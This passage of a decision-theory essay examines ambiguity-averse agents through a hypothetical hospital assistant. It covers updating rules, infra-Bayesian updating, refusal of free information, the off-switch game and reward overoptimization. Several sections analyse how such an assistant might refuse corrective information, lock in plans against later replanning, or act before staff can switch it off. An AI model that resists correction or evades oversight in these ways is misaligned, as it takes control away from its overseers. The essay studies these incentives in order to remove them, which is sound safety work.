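To make the set rectangular, the assistant has to admit all such combinations, so the weight on R1 can be anything from 1/9 to 1. Plan g now guarantees nothing before the update, so the assistant plans to sedate and carries out its plan. To become consistent, it has discarded the only information it had about the weights and, with it, a plan that guaranteed 2/3. Kovach notes that full, partial and maximum-likelihood updating give the same result on a rectangular set, so the designer no longer has to choose among them.

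Rectangularity also depends on which question the staff answer. As Al-Najjar and Weinstein show for the urn, the original set is rectangular if the news is whether R1 is true, but not if it is whether R3 is true. They object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't apply to one ordinary question and not to another. Designers who control what the staff will report could choose a question for which the set is rectangular, but people rarely limit themselves to the questions a designer had in mind.

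The set of all weightings is rectangular for news that rules candidates out, because any combination of two weightings is itself a weighting. This also explains why plans made with the plain minimum don't reverse after such news.

### Updating in a way that supports the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. Their rule takes the plan the agent chose and finds the weightings under which the rest of that plan is still the best option. It then updates only the weightings that give the plan at least as high a value as one of these does.

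If the assistant planned to exercise, the rule keeps the weightings that give R2 at least as much weight as R1. After the staff rule out R3, the weight on R1 is between 1/3 and 1/2, so exercise guarantees 1/2 and sedation guarantees 1/3. If the assistant planned to sedate because the quiet routine was worthless, the weight on R1 after the same news is between 1/2 and 1, so sedation guarantees more than exercise. These are the largest sets of weightings that support each plan, but smaller sets can also work.

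Two assistants with the same initial weights and the same news can end up with no updated weighting in common if their plans differ. Hanany and Klibanoff return to the narrower range, with a weight on R2 between 1/4 and 5/12, and add a third option worth 19/36 (about 0.53) whether R1 or R2 is true. The new option doesn't change the initial plans. But to keep to its plan after the update, an assistant that planned to sedate must end up with a weight on R1 of at least 19/36, and one that planned to exercise must end up with at most 17/36.

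Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this a distortion of beliefs. They add that the rule gives little guidance beyond making the best plan and sticking to it. Someone who maximizes expected value can wait for the news and work out only the decision that comes up, which can be exponentially less work when there are many branches. Siniscalchi replies that a person who has given up consequentialism is supposed to let past plans affect later preferences, so this dependence can't count as a mistake in itself.

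Both points seem right, but the criticism is less damaging for software, because a program can store its plan and follow it without adjusting any weights. The adjusted weights matter only if another part of the system uses them as a summary of the evidence, and designers should prevent that.

Dynamic consistency can also be too strict a requirement. Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the chosen plan stays optimal after the update. They prove that no updating rule of this kind can also preserve the agent's ranking of all the plans it rejected.

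### Foresight without commitment

Siniscalchi favours keeping consequentialism and letting preferences change. The agent predicts the choices it will want to make later, treats those choices as fixed, and picks the best first step. Economists call this *consistent planning* or sophistication.

The assistant that could give up 0.1 points to keep its options open would foresee that it will sedate after the staff rule out R3. Keeping them open would therefore earn 0.1 points less than f under every candidate, so it commits to f instead. Foresight saves it 0.1 points, but it is still guaranteed only 1/3 instead of the 2/3 that g offers.

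The agent may therefore value ways to commit itself to a plan, and may even prefer not to hear the staff's answer. Siniscalchi argues that such preferences reflect the value of commitment and don't show that information is bad in itself. People often find commitment hard to arrange, but designers can supply it easily by fixing the policy before deployment. If they don't, an assistant that foresees its change of mind has a reason to stop its later self from replanning, for example by locking the exercise programme in place. Designers who want to be able to correct the assistant may not want it to have that incentive.

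Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, questions whether the standard examples contain a broken plan. Hill describes an investor in a drug company whose product may perform regularly, well or badly. The usual argument assumes that the investor expects to learn only whether the performance was bad, but the company might report everything, or nothing. If the investor makes an initial choice with several possible reports in mind, that choice may agree with some later preferences and not with others. Hill argues that dynamic consistency should apply only to the contingencies the investor planned for.

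Hill proves that if the investor and the theorist agree on the possible reports, the investor's set of probabilities must essentially be rectangular. An investor who makes Ellsberg's choices must therefore have had different reports in mind from the theorist, and so hasn't violated the principle.

This defence is reasonable for a person whose expectations nobody wrote down, but weaker for the hospital assistant, which may have an explicit list of the messages it can receive. If, according to that list, the staff will report only whether quiet was the goal, Hill's result requires a rectangular set, and the assistant must again discard what it knows about R1.

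### The infra-Bayesian update

An agent can also preserve its plan by remembering what the other branches were worth. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, uses this idea. It is meant for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. The agent has a set of partial descriptions of the world and maximizes its worst-case expected reward over that set.

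Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain the update and implement it. Each member of the set has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. It values a reward function f, defined over whole histories, at

λ · E_μ[f] + b.

When the agent observes something, it removes the histories that the observation rules out. Unlike Bayes' rule, it doesn't rescale each distribution separately to add up to 1, so a distribution that gave the observation a low probability now has a small scale. It also adds the expected reward from the removed histories to b. Finally, it rescales the whole set together, which doesn't affect its choices.

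In the hospital example, only the two extreme weightings matter. Suppose the assistant planned to exercise, the quiet routine was worth 1 point, and the staff have ruled out R3.

| Original weights on R1, R2, R3 | Offset from the lost branch | Sedation | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 |
| Lowest | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The assistant keeps to its plan. Exercise fell to 0 under full Bayesian updating because that update turned the second row into certainty about R1 and dropped the offset. If the quiet routine had been worth nothing, both offsets would be 0, exercise would score 0 and sedation would score 1/3, which also matches the plan.

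The same method makes the assistant listen to the nurse. After the answer "comfort", R1 has a scale of 0.9 and no offset, because B would have earned nothing under R1. R2 has a scale of 0.1 and an offset of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Policy A then scores 7.2 and C scores 3.6. Because the reward function covers whole histories, it also counts the 4 points already earned under R1, so the assistant chooses L over M.

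Gilboa and Schmeidler described the underlying idea in 1993 in terms of preferences. An agent compares two options after an event by holding fixed what would have happened if the event had not occurred, then ranking the complete plans by its original preferences. The offset stores the relevant part of that comparison as one number for each extreme weighting, which makes it more flexible than a stored plan. For example, if a new treatment worth 0.9 points under both R1 and R2 becomes available after the staff's answer, the treatment scores 0.9 and the assistant adopts it.

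However, the sunk-cost objection applies in full. Suppose that after the staff have ruled out R3, a technician points out that the quiet routine would never have worked. The offset falls to 0, and the assistant switches from exercise to sedation because of a fault in a routine it was never going to run. The agent also has to know what it would have done on the other branches and what that would have earned.

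### Testing an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues first checked their program on ordinary two-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of a reward. When its beliefs contained no ambiguity, the program behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

In the next test, the infra-Bayesian agent faced a two-armed bandit. The first arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, so past results did not help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Bayesian agents that were certain of a particular pair of probabilities could choose the first arm and average as little as 0.3. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so this test mostly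 shows the danger of an arbitrary and overconfident prior.

In the most informative test, one arm paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agents had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm paid more, but treated whether the world was safe or risky as ambiguous.

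| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward. A version that sometimes explored did almost as badly when it had the wrong prior, with a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

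The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with an accurate prior when risky worlds were common, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds it had about 100 times the regret of the accurate Bayesian, because it kept avoiding the better arm.

The comparison favors the infra-Bayesian agent more than it appears to. The regret figures imply that pulling the trapped arm lost 9.6 points on average, while avoiding the better arm in a safe world lost 0.4. An expected-value maximizer that knew which arm had the higher reward would therefore avoid that arm whenever it thought a risky world was more than 4% likely. The Bayesian agent that failed had a 1% prior on a risky world, and the team tested no prior between 1% and 99%.

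None of these tests shows whether the update prevents plan reversals, because in all of them the agent faces the same kind of choice at every step and its actions don't affect which situations come next. Aryal and colleagues leave problems with several dependent steps to future work, and those are where an agent would need to remember the branches it didn't take.

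## When an ambiguity-averse agent refuses free information

An agent that expects news to change its mind can try to avoid the news. An expected-value maximizer has no reason to do this when the information is free, meaning that hearing it doesn't change the agent's options or how good their outcomes are. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision if the agent has a single set of weights and updates them by Bayes' rule. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

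Suppose the hospital assistant gives R1 (comfort) and R2 (recovery) equal weights, and a nurse who is right 90% of the time is about to name the goal. Each entry below is the probability of the nurse's answer multiplied by the policy's expected value after that answer.

| Policy | "Comfort" | "Recovery" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| B | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best entry in each column | 4.5 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

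Without the answer, the assistant has to pick one row, and the best total is 5. With the answer, it can pick the best entry in each column, for a total of 8.1. If v(j, k) is the entry for policy j and answer k, Good's theorem is

Σₖ maxⱼ v(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ v(j, k).

To prove it, take the policy with the highest total. The best entry in each column is at least as large as that policy's entry, so the best entries add up to at least that policy's total. They add up to more if some answer would lead the agent to a better policy.

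### Paying not to know

The proof relies on a plan's score being the sum of its scores after each answer, which isn't true of worst-case scores. In the three-candidate example, R1 has a weight of exactly 1/3, and R2 and R3 (a quiet ward) share the rest in unknown proportion. Suppose the quiet routine starts automatically if quiet was the goal, so the assistant only has to choose between sedation and exercise in case it wasn't. It can choose today or wait until the staff say whether quiet was the goal.

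| Decision | Treatment if quiet wasn't the goal | Lowest expected value today |
|---|---|---|
| Choose today | Exercise (plan g) | 2/3 |
| Wait for the answer | Sedation (plan f) | 1/3 |

An assistant that foresees its own reversal would therefore give up as much as 1/3 of a point to avoid learning whether R3 is true. If it can toss a coin after the answer and stick to the result, waiting is worth 1/2 and it would give up at most 1/6. In practice, it might accept such a loss by starting the exercise programme early, before the staff have met to discuss the goal.

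An assistant that treats every weighting as admissible has no reason to avoid this answer, because ruling out a candidate doesn't reverse its plans. But it would ignore the nurse's answer, so even a tiny drawback to asking would stop it.

An agent using the smooth ambiguity rule doesn't refuse free information when the true reward determines the staff's answer. A plan's score is then an average of φ(V) over the candidates, and Good's proof works with φ(V) in place of V. The same is true of multiplier preferences. The proof fails when the nurse can make mistakes, because both rules average over the nurse's possible answers before applying φ.

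### Dilation

Sometimes every possible answer makes the agent less certain about some event, because the new range of probabilities for that event strictly contains the old one. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) call this *dilation* in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. The staff's answer about R3 isn't a case of dilation, because if they say that quiet was the goal, the weight on R1 becomes exactly 0.

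*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives a two-urn example that is easy to adapt. Suppose the designers built half of their assistants for comfort and half for recovery. Half of the assistants have odd serial numbers, but nobody knows how the numbers relate to the goals. An assistant that doesn't know its serial number puts a weight of exactly 1/2 on R1 and chooses policy A, worth 5. If it looks at the number, the weight could be anything from 0 to 1, whether the number is odd or even. A's worst case is then 0, so the assistant switches to C, worth 4. It would therefore give up as much as 1 point to avoid seeing its serial number.

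Good's theorem still applies to each weighting in the set on its own. Bradley and Steele explain the conflict by comparing the weightings to members of a committee. Each member would be willing to look at the number if they could choose the treatment afterwards. But the committee will choose by the worst case, and every member expects that choice to be worse than A.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, defend ignoring information in such cases. In their example, a doctor must diagnose either flu or tuberculosis and learns the patient's neighbourhood, but doesn't know how it relates to either disease. Suppose 10% of patients have tuberculosis. A doctor who ignores the neighbourhood and always diagnoses flu is wrong 10% of the time. One who updates on the neighbourhood and then guards against the worst case tosses a coin and is wrong half the time. Grünwald and Halpern prove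 that ignoring the observation gives the best worst-case result when nothing is known about how it relates to the outcome. However, a doctor has a reason to pay to avoid learning the neighbourhood only if they can't stop themselves from reacting to it, since otherwise they can simply ignore it.

Designers can't easily choose a weight set that avoids dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and the staff say only whether the result "matches" the goal, where heads matches comfort and tails matches recovery. If the weight on comfort is w, the probability of heads changes from 1/2 to w after "match" and to 1 − w after "no match". So if w ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability of heads also ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 after either answer. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, state more generally that if fair coins exist, only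 an agent with exact probabilities is immune to dilation.

### The off-switch game

When people correct an agent, they also give it information about its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot considering an action. The robot can act at once, bypassing human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Shutdown is worth 0, and the action is worth U, which the person knows and the robot doesn't.

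A rational person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is higher, so it is never worse than acting or shutting down. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting has a strictly higher expected value than both. For example, suppose a new sedative is worth 10 under R1 and −8 under R2, compared with leaving the patient untreated. With equal weights, giving it at once is worth 1 and asking first is worth 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to Good's theorem, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive or negative.

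The analysis also covers people who make mistakes, such as a toddler alone in a self-driving car. The robot has less reason to defer to a person when it is more certain about U or when the person is less reliable.

### Neth's argument and maxmin

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that uncertainty about human preferences doesn't guarantee deference, partly because an agent may not value learning. Neth says this can happen under risk-weighted expected utility, which can give extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known; under other rules that relax the independence axiom; and under rules for imprecise probabilities, including ambiguity-averse ones. The argument covers maxmin, though Neth doesn't name it, because maxmin relaxes independence and uses a set of probabilities. Neth also cites Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example of refused information, which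 uses maxmin.

An expected-value maximizer can also refuse information if it isn't certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth thinks advanced agents should have some doubt about this, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction.

But the argument about learning needs a richer setting than the original game. With a reliable person, waiting is at least as good as acting or shutting down whatever U is, so any rule that satisfies monotonicity ranks it at least as high. This holds even if the robot hears the person's verdict and then makes its own choice. After approval, acting is at least as good as shutdown under every remaining candidate, and after rejection it is worse under all of them. A maxmin agent has a reason to refuse only when the answer leaves no option that is best under every remaining candidate, as when the staff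 rule out quiet without saying which of the other goals is right.

Neth's other argument concerns misleading answers, and it applies to ordinary expected-value maximizers. For example, an assistant might think a hotel booking is equally likely to have any value between −10 and 90 for its user. Booking at once then has an expected value of 40. If the user answers wrongly with probability ε, asking first and obeying the answer has an expected value of 40.5 − 41ε, which is below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. If the assistant could hear the answer and then decide for itself, listening would never be worse than booking at once. But at an error rate of 2% it would book the hotel whatever the user said, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

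Ambiguity aversion can make an agent more willing to defer in such cases. Suppose the staff make the wrong decision about the sedative 10% of the time, and their decision takes effect automatically.

| Choice | Value under R1 | Value under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the sedative at once | 10 | −8 |
| Ask and obey | 9 | −0.8 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |

An expected-value maximizer with a weight of 0.9 on R1 acts without asking, because acting is worth 8.2 and asking is worth 8.02. A maxmin agent with weights from 0.8 to 1 asks, because its lowest expected value is 7.04 if it asks and 6.4 if it acts.

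This advantage depends on the zero point of each reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of shutdown to 0 "without loss of generality", which is true for an expected-value maximizer but not for a maxmin agent. Suppose an untreated patient is in severe pain, so that shutdown is worth −20 under R1 and still 0 under R2. The differences between the choices stay the same under each reward, but under R1 the sedative is now worth −10 and asking is worth −11. The maxmin agent's lowest expected values are now −10 for acting and −11 for asking, so it acts without asking the staff. Designers can prevent this by setting shutdown to 0 under every candidate reward and measuring the other choices relative to it.

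### Is the refusal a mistake?

Siniscalchi regards the refusal as a trade-off between information and commitment. If an agent can commit to any plan, information never has negative value, because the agent can commit to ignoring it. In the example of plans f and g, the information has no value even if the agent can commit, because both plans are available without it.

Siniscalchi changes the example so that the information is useful. In the hospital example, suppose there is no automatic quiet routine and the assistant can only sedate or exercise its patients. Sedation is worth 1 point under R1 and R3, and exercise is worth 1 point under R2.

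| Situation | What the assistant does | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Sedates | 1/3 |
| Answer, with commitment | Sedates if quiet was the goal, otherwise exercises | 2/3 |
| Answer, without commitment | Sedates either way | 1/3 |

With commitment, the answer is worth 1/3 of a point. Without it, the assistant's later change of mind cancels the benefit exactly.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes, because the urge to smoke has a physical cause. But they think someone who dislikes the choices a decision model leads to should change the model. Siniscalchi replies that the person has already had time to reconsider, and that we should take the preferences that remain as given. This is a fair defence of a person's choices, but it is weaker for software, because designers choose the decision rule and can replace it.

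Hill argues that information an agent refuses is never really free, because an agent that accepts it may no longer expect to learn other things. Hill therefore uses one weight set for accepting the offer and another for declining it. Hill proves that a dynamically consistent agent welcomes the information, whatever options it will have later, if and only if its weight set after accepting lies inside its set after declining. In Hill's example, a drug-company investor expects a report on whether the product performs regularly, and someone offers to tell her whether it performs badly. She accepts if she will still get the report, but may refuse if the offer replaces it.

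Hill's condition is very strict in the hospital example. To meet it, an assistant that knows it will hear only whether quiet was the goal needs a rectangular set. In such a set, the probability that quiet wasn't the goal and the weight on R1 after that news vary independently. But their product must stay at 1/3, so neither can vary. Any rectangular set inside the original one therefore contains a single weighting, and the assistant can satisfy Hill's condition only by giving up ambiguity altogether. If it keeps some ambiguity, its refusal may be reasonable on Hill's account, but that doesn't help staff who need it to listen.

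Bradley and Steele conclude that agents should allow incomplete preferences rather than rank everything by the worst case. They prove that under maximality, refusing free information may be permissible but is never required. Suppose that under one weighting, every odd-numbered assistant serves comfort and every even-numbered one serves recovery. Looking at the serial number could lead to the right treatment each time, worth 9 on average, or the wrong one each time, worth 0. Not looking is worth 5, so it doesn't clearly beat looking. The general proof uses Good's theorem to show that, under each weighting, at least one permissible way of using the information is as good as refusing it. E-admissibility has the same property.

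Designers can use this result by adding a tie-breaker that makes the agent listen whenever listening is permissible. An agent that follows maximality would then always accept free information. It would still need another rule for choosing a treatment afterwards. If that rule were maxmin, the agent would foresee the reversal and would again have an incentive to refuse the information.

### Removing the incentive

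Designers who want to keep maxmin can remove the incentive to refuse free information by fixing the assistant's whole policy before deployment. If they fix plan g, its guarantee is 2/3 whether or not the assistant hears the answer early. An update rule that keeps track of what the other branches were worth, such as the infra-Bayesian one, also removes the incentive.

A rectangular weight set also removes the assistant's incentive to avoid the answer, because the assistant then plans to sedate with or without it. But this lowers the guarantee to 1/3, and the set may not be rectangular for the next question the staff ask.

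Commitment is therefore the better choice for questions the designers can foresee, but it doesn't cover corrections they didn't plan for, such as learning that the true goal was missing from the list of candidates. For those, the staff need an off switch that works without the assistant's agreement. Even with the switch, the assistant may have a reason to act before anyone can use it, especially if it thinks the staff often make mistakes.

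## Is ambiguity aversion rational for an artificial agent?

An assistant that gives up points to avoid an answer, or acts before the staff can correct it, may be following its decision rule exactly, so the fault may lie in the rule. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think it does. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's 2001 test, under which a choice is rational for someone who doesn't regret it after hearing it analyzed, without learning any new facts.

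Some common errors clearly fail this test. For example, many people judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, and feel embarrassed when someone explains the mistake. Ellsberg's choices are a harder case, because even Savage made them while knowing the argument against them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that people should also consider what these choices lead to, including letting sunk costs affect decisions and refusing free information. Siniscalchi regards these consequences as trade-offs that a person might accept without regret.

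### The case that it is a mistake

The basic argument against ambiguity aversion rests on Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a prize that two bets share should not affect the choice between them. The usual choices from Ellsberg's three-colour urn violate this principle. A defender can answer that the prize on yellow matters before the draw, because it gives the bet on black or yellow a known 2/3 chance of winning. The critic replies that only one ball is drawn, so nobody ever receives both the prize for black and the prize for yellow.

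Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the choices as a misapplied habit. Outside the laboratory, the person offering a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them, just as someone selling a used car often knows more about it than the buyer. Avoiding unknown odds is sensible there, and people may keep doing it even with an urn that nobody can manipulate. The economist Richard Zeckhauser has suggested that typical investors are too careless when the other side knows more and too cautious when the other side knows as little as they do.

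In 2014 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res, began a series of posts about maxmin expected utility with two bets on a coin whose chance of heads is known only to be between 40% and 60%. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and the other costs the same and pays $1.10 on tails. In the worst case, each bet has an expected loss of 6 cents, so a maxmin agent refuses either one offered alone, although it would accept both together and gain 10 cents for certain. Whatever the coin's bias, at least one of the bets has a positive expected value. A Bayesian refuses a bet only with a reason to expect a loss, for example if a bookmaker who knows the bias chooses which bet to offer.

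In the final post, *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule*, Soares objects that maxmin is cautious about only one kind of uncertainty. Suppose the hospital assistant can give a drug that has a 1% chance of being worth 1,000 points under both R1 (comfort) and R2 (recovery), and is otherwise worth −5 under both. Its expected value is 5.05 under each reward, so a maxmin assistant prefers it to policy C, which is worth 4, even though the drug harms 99 patients in 100.

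Maxmin can also be far too cautious. Soares imagines a tennis match that is already over. Someone following maxmin who treats the probability that a given player won as either 0 or 1, without knowing which, would refuse to bet on the player of their choice, even at odds of a billion to one in their favour.

Soares concludes that caution should be built into the utilities. A person may sensibly give up a little expected money to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $898, because that loss would hurt more than the extra money would help. Once the utilities measure everything the person cares about, they already account for this, and there is no reason to add more caution. This answer is incomplete for an agent with several candidate rewards, because the agent doesn't know which candidate measures what people care about. It could still average the candidates, but it would need weights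 and a common scale, and improving the utilities within R1 or R2 provides neither.

### How averse are people?

A strong and consistent human preference for known odds would make the habit explanation less convincing. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy in which about 80% of participants were ambiguity averse. Halevy also offered compound lotteries, where one known lottery determines which other lottery a person plays. Multiplying the probabilities turns these into ordinary lotteries, but 84% of participants didn't treat the two as equivalent. Of those who did, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the others were averse to it.

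That looks like a mistake in handling probabilities. But *Words or Numbers?* (2025) cites a later experiment in which an intervention designed to reduce aversion to compound lotteries had no effect on ambiguity aversion. The two aversions may occur together without one causing the other.

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, found much less aversion than they expected. They used decks of cards containing a known number of red cards, with the rest black or white in unknown proportion. By varying the share of red cards, they estimated two points for each person:

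- the share at which the person was indifferent between betting on red and betting on black;
- the share at which the person was indifferent between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white".

Someone who thinks black and white are equally likely is indifferent at a share of 1/3 in both cases. An ambiguity-averse person has a lower first share and a higher second share. About a third of the results fell in the intervals next to 1/3 on both measures, compared with the 6% expected from random answers. The average gap between the two shares was only about 0.01.

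Binmore and colleagues could explain the results by assuming that people treated black and white as about equally likely but sometimes answered inconsistently. In the best-fitting model, people departed from their underlying preference 20% of the time when that meant avoiding ambiguity, and 10% of the time when it meant seeking it. The researchers describe this as modest ambiguity aversion.

The figure may be low because the experimenters worked hard to remove suspicion of deceit. For a practice bet, they counted out the cards in front of the participants and used a machine to shuffle them. They also cite a study that found more ambiguity aversion after drawing attention to possible deceit. Both points fit the habit explanation.

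Binmore and colleagues counted people as ambiguity-averse only if they avoided ambiguity in two related comparisons, whereas some earlier studies had used only one. In the third version of their experiment, 73% of results suggested aversion on the first measure, but only 48% did on the second. Some of the studies they review also find that people tend to seek ambiguity when they face losses.

Designers therefore can't justify an ambiguity-averse assistant by saying that this is how people choose. Even a more uniform result wouldn't have shown that the choices are rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote the statistician Dennis Lindley, who compared inferring what is rational from what people choose to asking people for the sum of 2 and 2, getting an average of 4.31, and announcing that as the answer.

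### Beliefs without evidence

The best-known defence of ambiguity aversion comes from Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Andrew Postlewaite, who argue that rational beliefs should be supported by reasons as well as consistent. Savage's axioms require a precise probability for every event but permit almost any number. When the evidence doesn't support one number, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler think it can be more rational to admit this than to invent one. A hospital assistant that chooses policy A (sedation) over policy B (exercise) based on equal weights is relying on an invented number, while the case for policy C doesn't depend on one.

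Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that maxmin only replaces a subjective probability with a subjective set of probabilities. This is a fair criticism of a set from 0.3 to 0.6, because its boundaries need as much justification as a single weight. It applies less to the set of all weightings, but an assistant that uses that set and updates each weighting separately can't learn from fallible nurses. Maxmin is easiest to defend when designers have evidence for a range but none for any particular weight inside it.

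Another defence of ambiguity aversion is that an agent's list of hypotheses may leave out the truth. Suppose the assistant expects 90% of staff comments to praise comfort if R1 is true and 10% if R2 is true, with the rest praising recovery. But the staff care about both, a possibility not on its list. Of 100 comments, 55 praise comfort and 45 praise recovery. Each comment multiplies or divides the odds on R1 by 9, so the ten extra comments praising comfort turn even odds into 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. A Bayesian assistant becomes almost certain that only comfort matters.

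Ambiguity aversion doesn't prevent this by itself. If the assistant starts with weights on R1 from 0.01 to 0.99 and updates each of them, even the lowest ends up giving odds of 35 million to one in favour of R1. The assistant needs better hypotheses, such as a reward that combines comfort and recovery, or a partial hypothesis like "at least a third of comments will praise each". A Bayesian can add the combined reward to the list. But a partial hypothesis gives only a range of expected values, so an agent can't average over it without inventing the missing probabilities, whereas the worst-case rule can use the range directly. This seems the best argument for ambiguity aversion in an agent whose world is too complex for it to describe fully, and it is also the motivation for infra-Bayesianism.

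### When optimization exploits the reward

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept caution when someone can manipulate the odds. A learned reward may resemble this case even without a human opponent, because a planner that searches for the highest score tends to find plans that score higher than they should.

Suppose the true values of 1,000 treatment plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learned reward adds to each an independent error with the same distribution. The plan with the highest estimate will score about 4.6 on average, but its true value will average only 2.3. The errors average zero across all plans, but choosing the highest estimate tends to select a plan with a large positive error.

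A Bayesian can correct for this. If s is the standard deviation of the error, the best guess of a plan's true value is its estimate divided by 1 + s². The correction is larger for unfamiliar plans, where errors are likely to be larger:

| Plan | Estimated value | Standard deviation of error | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Unfamiliar | 10 | 3 | 1 |

The planner now prefers the familiar plan, as a cautious planner would, but it is only maximizing expected value. This account is also more precise than treating the search as an opponent, because an opponent could lower the value of whichever plan the agent chose, while a search only favours plans that the reward already overrates. It fits the experiments by Coste and colleagues, where penalizing disagreement between reward models prevented overoptimization, just as taking the lowest score did.

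The correction depends on knowing the size of the errors. If the standard deviation for the unfamiliar plan could be anywhere from 1 to 3, its corrected value could range from 5 down to 1, so the plan could rank above or below the familiar one. The formula also assumes independent errors, and it can't detect a confusion between comfort and recovery that affects every plan. Optimization is therefore a strong reason to discount surprising scores, but it justifies a worst-case rule only when designers can't estimate how large the errors are.

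Sometimes there is a real opponent, such as a drug company that knows the assistant relies on reported comfort and promotes a drug that improves patients' reports without making them feel better. A Bayesian would become suspicious of such drugs too. But a designer who can't predict what other companies will try may find it easier to compute the worst case over plausible tricks than to assign each one a probability.

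### Acting for someone else

An assistant usually makes decisions for other people, so perhaps it should adopt their attitude to ambiguity. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about risk, that an agent is best aligned with its users when its attitude to risk best fulfils their goals. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out that someone who delegates a task can't specify their preferences for every decision that may arise. The model then falls back on its own default attitude for the decisions they left unspecified.

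Designers can't infer a user's attitude to ambiguity from their attitude to risk. Buchak (2023) explains in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that any attitude to known odds can go with any attitude to unknown ones. Designers would have to ask about ambiguity separately, and the human experiments suggest that the answers would vary with the wording. They could apply the no-regret test by explaining the arguments to users and then following whichever attitude the users keep. Otherwise the assistant might copy a habit that its users would rather lose.

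This argument applies more naturally to investments than to uncertain rewards. An investor and the investor's assistant face the same unknown odds. But if the hospital's designers meant comfort, they know that, and only the assistant is unsure. To them, C is 6 points worse than A. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that caution makes sense when a better-informed party may act against one's interests, but here the better-informed party is on the assistant's side, so the natural response is to ask. The designers' attitude to ambiguity matters mainly when they can't be reached or never decided how to trade comfort against recovery.

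Decisions that affect many people raise the further question of what attitude a society should take toward ambiguity. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* defends the view that regulators sometimes can't assign probabilities to outcomes, possibly including some outcomes of AI. It warns that the worst-case rule, though a tempting response, has serious problems. Buchak shows that ambiguity aversion can give donors who want only to do as much good as possible a good reason to divide their money among several charities. Donors who are ambiguity neutral would need some other reason to diversify. An ambiguity-averse hospital could likewise divide its wards between sedation and exercise.

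### What language models choose

A language model already has tendencies from its training, whatever attitude to ambiguity its designers want. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put an Ellsberg question to twelve models. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each gave the ambiguity-averse answer in all 100 responses. The same models mostly gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as how to combine evidence, though Llama did so on only half. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they may have learned the usual human answer from the many published discussions of Ellsberg's urns.

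*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before answering. With known odds, the model closely followed expected value and showed little loss aversion. But when choosing between a known 50% chance and unknown odds, it usually chose the known chance. The paper calls its ambiguity aversion nearly complete.

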